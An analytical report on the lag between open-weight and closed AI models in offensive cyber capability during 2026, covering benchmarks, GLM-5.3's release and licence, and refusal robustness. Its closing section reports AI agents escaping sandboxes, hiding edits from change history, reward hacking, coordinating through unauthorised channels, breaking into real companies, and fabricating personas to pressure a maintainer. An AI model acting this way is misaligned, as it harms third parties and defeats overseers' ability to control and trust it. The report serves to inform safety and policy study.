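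The two institutes assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 more quickly. AISI had planned to wait for the weights, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot AI was due to publish them. The institutes tested the model on "The Last Ones" and ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a faulty version of the program and the patch that fixed it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores.

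| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws for which the model could run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was the first open model to complete "The Last Ones", succeeding once in ten attempts. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, the first closed model to complete the attack, less than four months earlier, in April. The lag on ExploitBench was still growing, because no open model had matched the leading closed models' full exploits.

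All the estimates measure how long open models took to close past gaps, and leave out the gaps that remain. AISI warned that its figure did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. As a rough projection, if open models stayed 4 to 7 months behind the trend, they would match Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after April 2026, between March and June 2027. An open model that was ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview was, could do so much sooner.

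Other groups' estimates for hacking fall within AISI's range. Lyptus Research measured the longest tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus used 291 tasks and put open models 5.7 months behind closed ones. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put GLM-5.3, by then the best open model on its index of security tests, 6 to 7 months behind.

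| Estimate | Open models | What the test measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models?* | First to cross each threshold | General ability | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
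| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General ability | 175 days at release |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on simulated networks |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Open models in general | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

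GLM-5.2 alone has lags from 3.4 months to almost 7, although it has only one release date.

### How effort changes the result

Results can also depend on how much effort testers put into the open model. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10% lower before CAISI used the instructions Z.ai recommends. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

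The number of tokens a model may use has a larger effect. According to Lyptus, GPT-5.3-Codex could complete hacking tasks that take a person 3.1 hours when given 2 million tokens, and 10.5 hours when given 10 million. Lyptus estimated that the length of task models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the extra tokens were equivalent to about ten months of progress, more than the lag between open and closed models.

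AISI gave all models the same number of tokens, which is a fair way to compare ability, but an attacker is more likely to have a fixed amount of money. At the prices AISI used, one full run of the network attack with Opus 4.5 costs as much as about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those 70 runs are much less useful than they sound, because repeated attempts often fail in the same way. Even so, equal token limits understate what a cheap open model offers an attacker.

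### When the clock starts

Raschka measured the lag from the date a closed model became publicly available, and he noted that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The starting date makes a large difference for a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners on 7 April. It sold a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June. If an open model had matched both on 7 September, the lag would have been five months from the restricted release and three from the public one. It would have been longer still if counted from the day Anthropic finished training.

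A simple example shows what this means for defenders. Suppose that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every four months, and that open models are four months behind. If C(t) is the task length for closed models after *t* months and O(t) the length for open ones, then

C(t) = C(0) × 2^(t/4)

O(t) = C(t − 4) = C(t) / 2

If open models trail closed ones by four months, and the length of the tasks both can complete doubles every four months, closed models can always complete tasks twice as long. For example, closed models might complete 12-hour tasks in January, 24-hour tasks in May and 48-hour tasks in September, while open models complete 6-hour, 12-hour and 24-hour tasks. Defenders with access to the best closed model would keep this advantage over attackers using open models. With the same lag but slower growth, the advantage would be smaller. Mozilla estimated a lag of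 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months, which would let closed models complete tasks 1.74 times as long.

This steady advantage protects users less than it seems to, because the attackers' tool is also improving and repairs take time. If a project takes the usual 90 days to fix a flaw and the update takes another 30 to reach most users, the repair takes the whole four months. Defenders who got the model in January would have to find a flaw almost immediately to protect most users by May. If they found it in February, users would be exposed for about a month.

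Suppose the developer finishes the model two months before announcing it. How long defenders have to prepare depends on when they get access and on what determines when the open model comes out.

| When defenders get access | Open model follows 4 months after the closed model is finished | Open model follows 4 months after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| When the model is finished | 4 months | 6 months |
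| At the announcement | 2 months | 4 months |

Secrecy helps defenders who can use the model during those two months, provided that rival developers can't make progress until the announcement. If rivals progress independently, secrecy hurts the defenders who have to wait, and a published estimate of the lag would fall from four months to two even though open developers were no faster. A shrinking lag may therefore mean that closed developers are holding their models back for longer.

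### Copying or independent progress

Which column of the table applies depends partly on how open developers keep up. One explanation is distillation, in which a developer sends many requests to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Restricting a model delays the open version if the developer depends on distillation, because it can't start copying the model until it has access, but not if the developer improves its models by its own methods.

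In February 2026, Anthropic accused Chinese developers of distilling its models. The White House made the same accusation in a memorandum of 23 April, saying that such copies can look comparable to the original on some tests but do not match its full performance. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) quotes the memorandum.

More specific accusations followed. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable.

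The timing makes the accusation about Kimi K3 harder to believe as a full explanation. Moonshot AI released K3 on 16 July, 37 days after Fable 5 came out, and Fable 5 was unavailable for part of that time. Moonshot AI could have used Fable 5's answers late in K3's training, but it didn't have enough time to build a model of K3's size from them.

The Decoder argued that K3's test results supported the accusation. K3 did well on general tests and badly on exploits, as one would expect of a model trained on Claude's answers, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. The institutes switched off the outer safeguards of the US models they tested, so they measured skills that an ordinary customer could hardly have copied. The argument is plausible, but K3 would show the same pattern if Moonshot AI had spent less effort on training it in hacking.

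Lebovic's evidence suggests that open models progressed independently. He tested models on ten scenarios built from flaws he and his colleagues had found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. The details of these flaws were not public, so developers could not have trained their models on the answers. GLM-5.1, which Z.ai had allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6. So did Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, another alleged copy. The closed models Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were still ahead of GLM-5.1.

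If a model scores higher on a private test than the model it allegedly copied, copying alone is unlikely to explain its skill. Post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model for particular kinds of work, could explain the rest. Hacking suits this kind of training because a computer can check whether an exploit worked. But ten scenarios are a small sample, and on the much larger tests run by AISI and CAISI, even GLM-5.2, the next version, only matched Opus 4.6.

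The two explanations are compatible, because a developer can train a model first on another model's answers and then through practice. The public evidence doesn't show how much each contributes. If distillation contributes a lot, filters and restricted access slow the development of open models as well as hindering individual criminals. If it contributes little, restriction mainly gives selected defenders earlier access.

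### A lag in capability is not a lag in risk

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology with uses in both medicine and weapons. It found the model a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, The Next Web reported. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish that part of the test, so the estimate of the hacking lag must rest mainly on other evidence.

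CAISI's results were less one-sided. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI used known tricks to get round its refusals. But it refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that didn't mention a crime, so an attacker who leaves out the purpose of a request would get help with hacking without altering the weights. The model also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the US models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

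Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said, "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." AISI and CAISI tested closed models without their outer safeguards, but a criminal who can't get past those safeguards may find the weaker GLM-5.2 more useful than Opus 4.7. One who can reliably defeat them would do better with Opus 4.7, at least until its developer noticed.

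## August and September 2026: GLM-5.3 is published with open weights

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model intended mainly for programming. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Three weeks earlier, the British and American testing institutes had reported that Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model at hacking, could not complete a full exploit for any of the 41 known Chrome flaws in ExploitBench.

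### Z.ai's own test results

Z.ai published results on three hacking tests. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks in which the model reviews code for a flaw and confirms that the flaw is real. ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether the model can turn a flaw into a working attack. ExploitGym has 869 tasks, each with a time limit. The table combines figures from Z.ai's model card and CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*.

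| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 2 hours | 29 | 36 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 6 hours | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

The model card attributes the Claude figures to Fable 5, the version Anthropic sells to the public, while CNA attributes them to Mythos 5. CNA's attribution is more plausible for the exploit tests, because Fable 5 passes hacking requests to an older model.

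GLM-5.3 came first on CyberGym, but it led Mythos 5 by only about ten tasks, and Z.ai ran each task once. A second run could easily reverse the order. The improvement over GLM-5.2, about 110 tasks, is too large to be due to chance. Noze's *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* also accepted the improvement but not the first-place ranking.

GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score of 54.4% includes credit for partial progress, so it does not mean that the model broke more than half of the flaws. The test divides the path from a first crash to full control into milestones and gives credit for each. For each flaw, Z.ai pooled everything the model had achieved over three revisions, then averaged the results across all 41 flaws. A model can therefore score points without finishing an exploit, as Kimi K3 did.

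Part of GLM-5.3's lead over other open models on ExploitGym comes from speed. Z.ai adjusted the time limits to each model's usual speed, which is 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, so GLM-5.3 could write nearly three times as much in two hours. It is fairer to compare GLM-5.3's two-hour result with Kimi K3's six-hour result, because the two models could write about the same amount in those times. GLM-5.3 still solved more tasks, 105 to Kimi K3's 70.

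GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributed every gain to post-training. That training more than tripled the number of ExploitGym tasks the model could solve, and Z.ai announced the result 59 days after publishing GLM-5.2. In 2025, OpenAI had found that extra hacking practice barely improved gpt-oss, but it trained the model on 264 puzzles, while Z.ai used longer and more varied tasks. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so another well-equipped group could have tried the same training. Anyone who tested only the published version of GLM-5.2 would have badly underestimated how much further training could improve it.

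Z.ai called the hacking skill "emergent" and said it had developed faster than expected as post-training grew. Axios reported that the company had trained the model specifically for cybersecurity. Both accounts can be true, since a company can train for a skill and still be surprised by how well the model learns it. If the skill comes mainly from learning to program, leaving hacking exercises out of the next model's training might not prevent it, and a developer can hardly leave out programming.

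### What happened during the delay

Z.ai delayed only the weights. According to SemiAnalysis, people could use GLM-5.3 from the start through Z.ai's API, its subscription for programmers and its programming tool ZCode. The release was therefore staged, from hosted access to open weights, but Z.ai announced the length of the first stage in advance instead of letting it depend on the test results.

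On its own servers, Z.ai screened risky requests and monitored the model's work. It had also trained the model to reject malicious tasks while still helping with bug fixes, teaching and authorised security tests. CNA reported that the company also promised a "trusted access" programme, which would limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users.

Of these protections, only the trained refusals would apply to a downloaded copy. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasted these temporary restrictions with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of hacking.

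Z.ai spent the two weeks evaluating the model's safety with vetted security partners. It published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash on 27 August and those of the full model on 28 August. Cornelißen thought outsiders could not judge what the delay had achieved, but he found it remarkable that a company known for quick releases had postponed one because of the model's hacking ability. Baptista and Chen quoted a more favourable view, that "open-weight risk management practices in China are becoming more sophisticated".

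Two weeks may be enough to train better refusals, but it is too short for software makers to fix many flaws. Z.ai said that it and Chinese security teams had used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, the oldest dating from 1981. On 18 August, ten days before anyone could download the model, the public register of these flaws listed 53 as disclosed and 2,383 as still under embargo. The register does not show how many were still open to attack, because an embargoed flaw may already have a fix on the way.

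According to Noze, the 2,436 flaws were the output of a disclosure programme involving many people, so the total does not measure what GLM-5.3 can do by itself. Noze found that one company, Clouditera Security, had submitted 1,364 of them, and that laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities had submitted several hundred more. The sources also disagree on how serious the flaws are. SemiAnalysis described 1,097 of them as medium to high in severity, while Noze put the same number in the register's critical and high categories.

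### The licence

Accounts of the licence differ. Some describe GLM-5.3 as published under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the software. Others mention a security review for very large companies.

Z.ai's own terms confirm the second account. Cornelißen found on Z.ai's Hugging Face entry that the full model has its own licence, named "glm-5.3". It resembles the MIT licence and allows anyone to use, alter, fine-tune, pass on and sell the model, but adds one condition, which *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reproduced in full. A company must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use if it runs a "Model as a Service" business and, together with its affiliates, takes in more than $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months.

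The confusion probably arose because GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3-Flash do have the plain MIT licence. Z.ai defines a model-as-a-service business as one that gives others access to the model or to fine-tuning with real control over inputs, parameters or training data. The definition excludes certain products for end users, according to Noze's *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method*.

In practice, the condition applies to a few very large cloud companies, which already have security departments and know who their customers are. Small hosting companies and private individuals need no review. Brand and Lambert pointed out that the English text does not define "affiliates", so some honest businesses may hesitate to use the model. They described the change as part of a wider trend in 2026, in which leading Chinese developers tightened their licences while Google and Meta adopted more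 open ones. The tighter terms protect revenue as well as safety. Kimi K3's licence, for example, requires a commercial agreement from anyone who sells access to the model.

### CAISI's assessment

CAISI, the US government's testing body, published its assessment on 17 September, 20 days after the full model's weights came out. It judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading US models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

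In July, CAISI had also put GLM-5.2 four months behind the leading US models in hacking. GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking than GLM-5.2, so the unchanged lag means that the US models had improved by a similar amount.

Four months before August was April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. CAISI's estimate is therefore consistent with GLM-5.3 having reached roughly the level Anthropic restricted that month. A four-month lag could still mean a large gap in ability. In Z.ai's own table, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved about twice as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.3.

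### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic published its own assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, on 29 September. In it, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived five months after Anthropic announced it.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai for programmers' business. It keeps its own weights closed, was calling for regulation, and was considering a stock-market listing, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Anthropic therefore had reason to present a free rival as dangerous, and Z.ai had reason to present the same model as powerful, so their agreement on its hacking skill is weaker evidence than it appears. CAISI's result counts for more because CAISI sells no models.

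Anthropic first ran ExploitBench, but counted only complete exploits and gave no credit for partial progress. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. These are success rates of 12.2% and 13.7%, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. If *p* and *q* are the two success rates and *n* is the number of attempts each model made, the standard error of the difference is

√(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n) = 2.3 percentage points

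The usual 95% margin is about twice the standard error, so the true difference could be anywhere from 3 points in GLM-5.3's favour to 6 points in Mythos Preview's. If the models were equally good, a gap of six or more successes would still appear more than half the time.

This calculation treats all 410 attempts as independent, which they probably were not. They average ten for each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, and a model that can exploit a flaw once can often do so again. Fifty successes could come from five flaws exploited every time or from many flaws exploited once or twice. In the worst case, the margin would be about three times as wide. The totals also don't show whether the two models exploited the same flaws. The result is good evidence that GLM-5.3 performs in the same range as Mythos Preview on this test, but it is poor evidence of which model is better.

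Anthropic built the second benchmark, Binary Exploitation, to measure whether a model can take full control of what a program does next. Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 did this in 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Mythos Preview's rate was 6%. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open-weight model, scored zero.

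With so few successes, a difference of two tasks in a hundred means very little. Even the difference between 4 and 0 is not conclusive for any one pair of models, because a model with a true success rate of 3% would fail all 100 tasks about one time in twenty. But four other models scored zero, which makes it unlikely that GLM-5.3's score was due to luck.

Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session, the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs programs embedded in web pages. It linked them into an exploit that could read any file on a computer whose user visited a malicious page. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in software for network devices. They worked in isolated environments.

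The browser session is closer to a real attack than the benchmarks are, because nobody had given the model a list of flaws to start from. It is also harder to interpret, because a single success does not give a success rate, and professional model testers know which results to pursue and when to intervene. The session shows what specialists could do with GLM-5.3, but it is little evidence of how much the model would help a beginner.

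In another experiment, the researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome. The model combined them into an exploit for ARM64 computers. The work took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of model time, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Tom's Hardware estimated that that amount would buy between 100 million and 300 million tokens, up to three times what AISI allows for one simulated network attack.

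The exploit would not work on an updated browser, so the experiment tests how dangerous the patch gap has become. The price does not account for the researchers' skill or any failed attempts. It is also the price on Z.ai's own service, where the company can monitor its customers' activity. Renting two B200 chips for eight hours to run the model privately would cost about $136 to $152 at autumn prices, though the same chips could be used for several exploits at once.

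GLM-5.3-Flash was available for free under the name "Ox-Alpha" before Z.ai revealed that it had made the model. Brand and Lambert described this as a way to build interest, since people spent days guessing who the developer was. During that time, users did not know which company was responsible for a model that could write such exploits.

### How well the refusals held

Tom's Hardware reported that GLM-5.3, as released, refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models. However, in Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques for getting around the refusals succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues said the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic also made altered copies of GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, which refused only 6% and 14% of harmful requests, respectively. According to Kumari, the altered GLM-5.3 could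 still do most of its normal work.

Altered copies of GLM-5.3 appeared online within days of publication. Hugging Face counted about 410,000 downloads of the original in one month.

Fasano and colleagues wrote that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards". That describes the result accurately but is a little unfair to Z.ai, which had trained the model to refuse harmful requests and had filters on its own servers. CAISI had also found that GLM-5.2's refusals were possibly more robust against hostile prompts than those of other Chinese open models. Anthropic compared Claude with all its protections to a model that has only its trained refusals when others run it outside its developer's servers.

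### Whether the restricted ability is now public

GLM-5.3's weights came out 143 days after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, Z.ai published the weights of a model with a comparable ability to write exploits. The rough projection from Epoch AI's trend had open-weight models matching Mythos Preview between March and June 2027. GLM-5.3 did so on ExploitBench about seven months before the start of that range.

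There is good evidence that one restricted ability, writing exploits, has become public, and it is the one that worried Anthropic most in April. GLM-5.3 can write complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine about as often as Mythos Preview, and the results on Binary Exploitation are consistent with this conclusion.

The claim is weaker for finding new flaws. GLM-5.3's CyberGym score is excellent, but Mythos Preview's reputation comes from searching thousands of real programs, and nobody has published a comparison in which both models searched the same code with the same budget. Z.ai's count of 2,436 flaws cannot be compared directly with the more than 10,000 that Anthropic and its partners had found by May, because different people used the models on different software and counted in different ways.

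Anthropic's two benchmarks also don't test whether a model can break into a company's network and move through dozens of machines. Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack in April. GLM-5.2 lagged further behind on AISI's simulated networks than on its short tasks, so GLM-5.3 may well trail Mythos Preview by more on long network attacks than on single exploits.

The closest evidence comes from the security company Irregular, whose results The Straits Times reported in the autumn. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate test that was not identical. Irregular did not report a result for Mythos Preview with these results. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) also covered Irregular's finding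 that the model broke instructions in some tests, which is a reason to be careful with scores that count only correct answers.

GLM-5.3 trails the models that were still restricted when it came out. Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, compared with 54.4% for GLM-5.3, and solved 247 ExploitGym tasks in six hours, compared with 130 for GLM-5.3. Z.ai had published an approximation of the model Anthropic withheld in April, but vetted defenders were already using a better one. They needed the better model because most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no known patch, and anyone with GLM-5.3 could look for them too.

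None of these tests measures how much damage people will do with the model. That depends on how many attackers are willing and able to run it, what they could already do without it, and how quickly their targets install updates.

### The dispute over publishing it

Z.ai presented the release as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions. It argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few companies with closed models should not control those tools. CNA reported that Z.ai would also start Open Source Shield, an initiative to audit selected projects, give defenders access to the model and add code auditing to ZCode.

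The argument addresses a weakness in Project Glasswing, which reached only a small fraction of the defenders who needed such a model. The filters on public models also hindered honest users. Cornelißen mentioned an open-source maintainer who had asked a commercial model that same week to analyse a flaw in his own software and been refused. A company with its own GPUs could now use GLM-5.3 for such work. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledged that the model's abilities could help defenders.

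Most of Z.ai's argument supports wide access, which does not require published weights. Small teams could already use GLM-5.3 through the API at a low price, and Z.ai could have offered them its trusted access programme there. Publishing the weights particularly helped defenders who are not allowed to send their code to an outside company and those whose legitimate requests a hosted service would block. It may do less for the volunteers who maintain open-source software. They already lacked time to write fixes, and another model that finds flaws may add to their workload unless it also writes patches they can trust.

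OpenAI objected within days, before the weights were published. On 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models whose hacking skills are at or near the best available. The warning was consistent with OpenAI's own practice, since it had published the weights of gpt-oss a year earlier after concluding that the model was weak at hacking even with extra training. OpenAI also sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it had a commercial reason to want GLM-5.3's weights withheld.

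Cornelißen thought the release lowered the barrier for attackers less than the headlines suggested. Anyone who can afford the hardware to run GLM-5.3 could also have paid $20 for access to a hosted model. This is a sound point about cost, but Cornelißen also noted that no supplier can block the use of a privately run copy.

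## April to December 2026: how test versions misbehaved and what this means for open models

The main worry about GLM-5.3 was that criminals would use it. Between April and August 2026, developers and testers also reported that restricted test versions had misbehaved without any criminal involvement. While working on assigned tests, models attacked real companies or tried to deceive real people, although nobody had asked them to go outside the test. The problem was the models' disposition, though a less capable model with the same disposition could have done little harm.

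### An early Mythos Preview leaves its sandbox

Anthropic tests new models in a sandbox, an isolated computer system with no intended route to the internet. To test one of these sandboxes, its researchers asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to break out and message Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at the company. The model broke out and emailed Bowman while he was in a park, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*.

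The model had been assigned to escape, but it then posted details of its method, unasked, on several websites that Futurism describes as hard to find but public. In rare cases during testing, it also tried to hide actions it appeared to know were against the rules. It once edited files without permission and kept the edits out of the change history.

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview got round restrictions less often than its earlier models. But a model that breaks rules less often can still be more dangerous if each breach can do more damage. Programming agents, for example, often run on the user's own computer. Understanding AI wrote that the worst an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 could do there was wreck that machine, but that a model with Mythos Preview's hacking skills might do worse.

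### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran the exploit-writing test ExploitGym with many agents, which are copies of a model that work by themselves with software tools. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell, and others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline, but they all shared a software installation service that had internet access. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used it to reach the internet and leave each other messages.

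From 11 to 13 July, agents looking for the test's solutions broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. An inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI agents, found that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message channel (summarised in Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

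Most of the agents had already got the answers they needed by cheating. After reading the published paper on ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to check how they had got those answers, and they kept attacking Hugging Face hoping to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the break-in would not have raised their scores. The agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the company's set, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

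OpenAI had left off several protections that its customers' models have, including the usual standing instructions, the classifiers and an automatic review of risky actions. It also had not connected the monitors that read the reasoning an agent writes as it works. The company later estimated that these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In a test it built afterwards, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

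Training had also encouraged the behavior. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for shortcuts, and some earned rewards for it. One agent, tasked with recreating a program, exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied it and received a high score. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the developer did not intend.

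An internal OpenAI team had already observed the message channel and unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool flagged the same activity, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, and on 16 July its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed it to an autonomous AI system. OpenAI began its own investigation three days later. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they no longer worked.

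Agents with the same weights behaved differently. Some read the messages and declined to take part, describing the activity as unethical in their reasoning text. Another at first judged that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A disposition is therefore better understood as a probability of acting a certain way than as a fixed trait, and that probability can change with what an agent reads.

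### Anthropic finds three breaches of its own

In response to OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the runs took place in, or interacted with, an environment belonging to the security company Irregular. The models were told in their prompt that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed gave them access.

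Anthropic had also left off the classifiers and monitoring it uses for customers, though the models kept their safety training. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

The three models involved behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In all four runs its reasoning text eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.
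- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Its reasoning text noted early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated. One supposed clue was that the computers' clocks showed 2026.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped after working out that the target was real.

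Anthropic judged these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which is a failure to give the model the right aims and limits. That judgment is fair for the first steps, since the models had instructions to attack and false information about where they were. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after the evidence had changed. Anthropic also conceded that Mythos 5 had gone too far, whatever it took its surroundings to be.

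OpenAI (2026) separately reported that one of its models, also tested in Irregular's environment, had used a basic flaw to break into a real website that shared its name with a fictional target. Again, the model had been told it was offline, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

### The 19 unsanctioned actions at AISI

Anthropic cautiously suggested that its newer models might respond better than its older ones, because only the newest of the three stopped. Events at AISI that same week weaken that suggestion, at least for Mythos 5. AISI was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of those runs.

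| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said several cases had come close to causing it.

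This time the internet access was deliberate rather than the result of a misconfiguration. AISI had allowed it so that agents could download tools as a real attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers to measure full capability. On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The team relied on general network monitoring because AISI had no system for monitoring the evaluation itself.

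Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. If the two models were equally prone to misbehave and the runs were independent, a split this lopsided against Mythos 5 would occur less than 2% of the time. But the runs were not independent, so a single bad run can inflate the count for all the runs after it. One agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, and GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another company's agent had left exposed.

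The task also pushed the agents towards misconduct. Some prompts contained an error that made the challenge seem impossible to solve by permitted means, and AISI had not told the agents what they could use the internet for. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

### What would carry over to an open model

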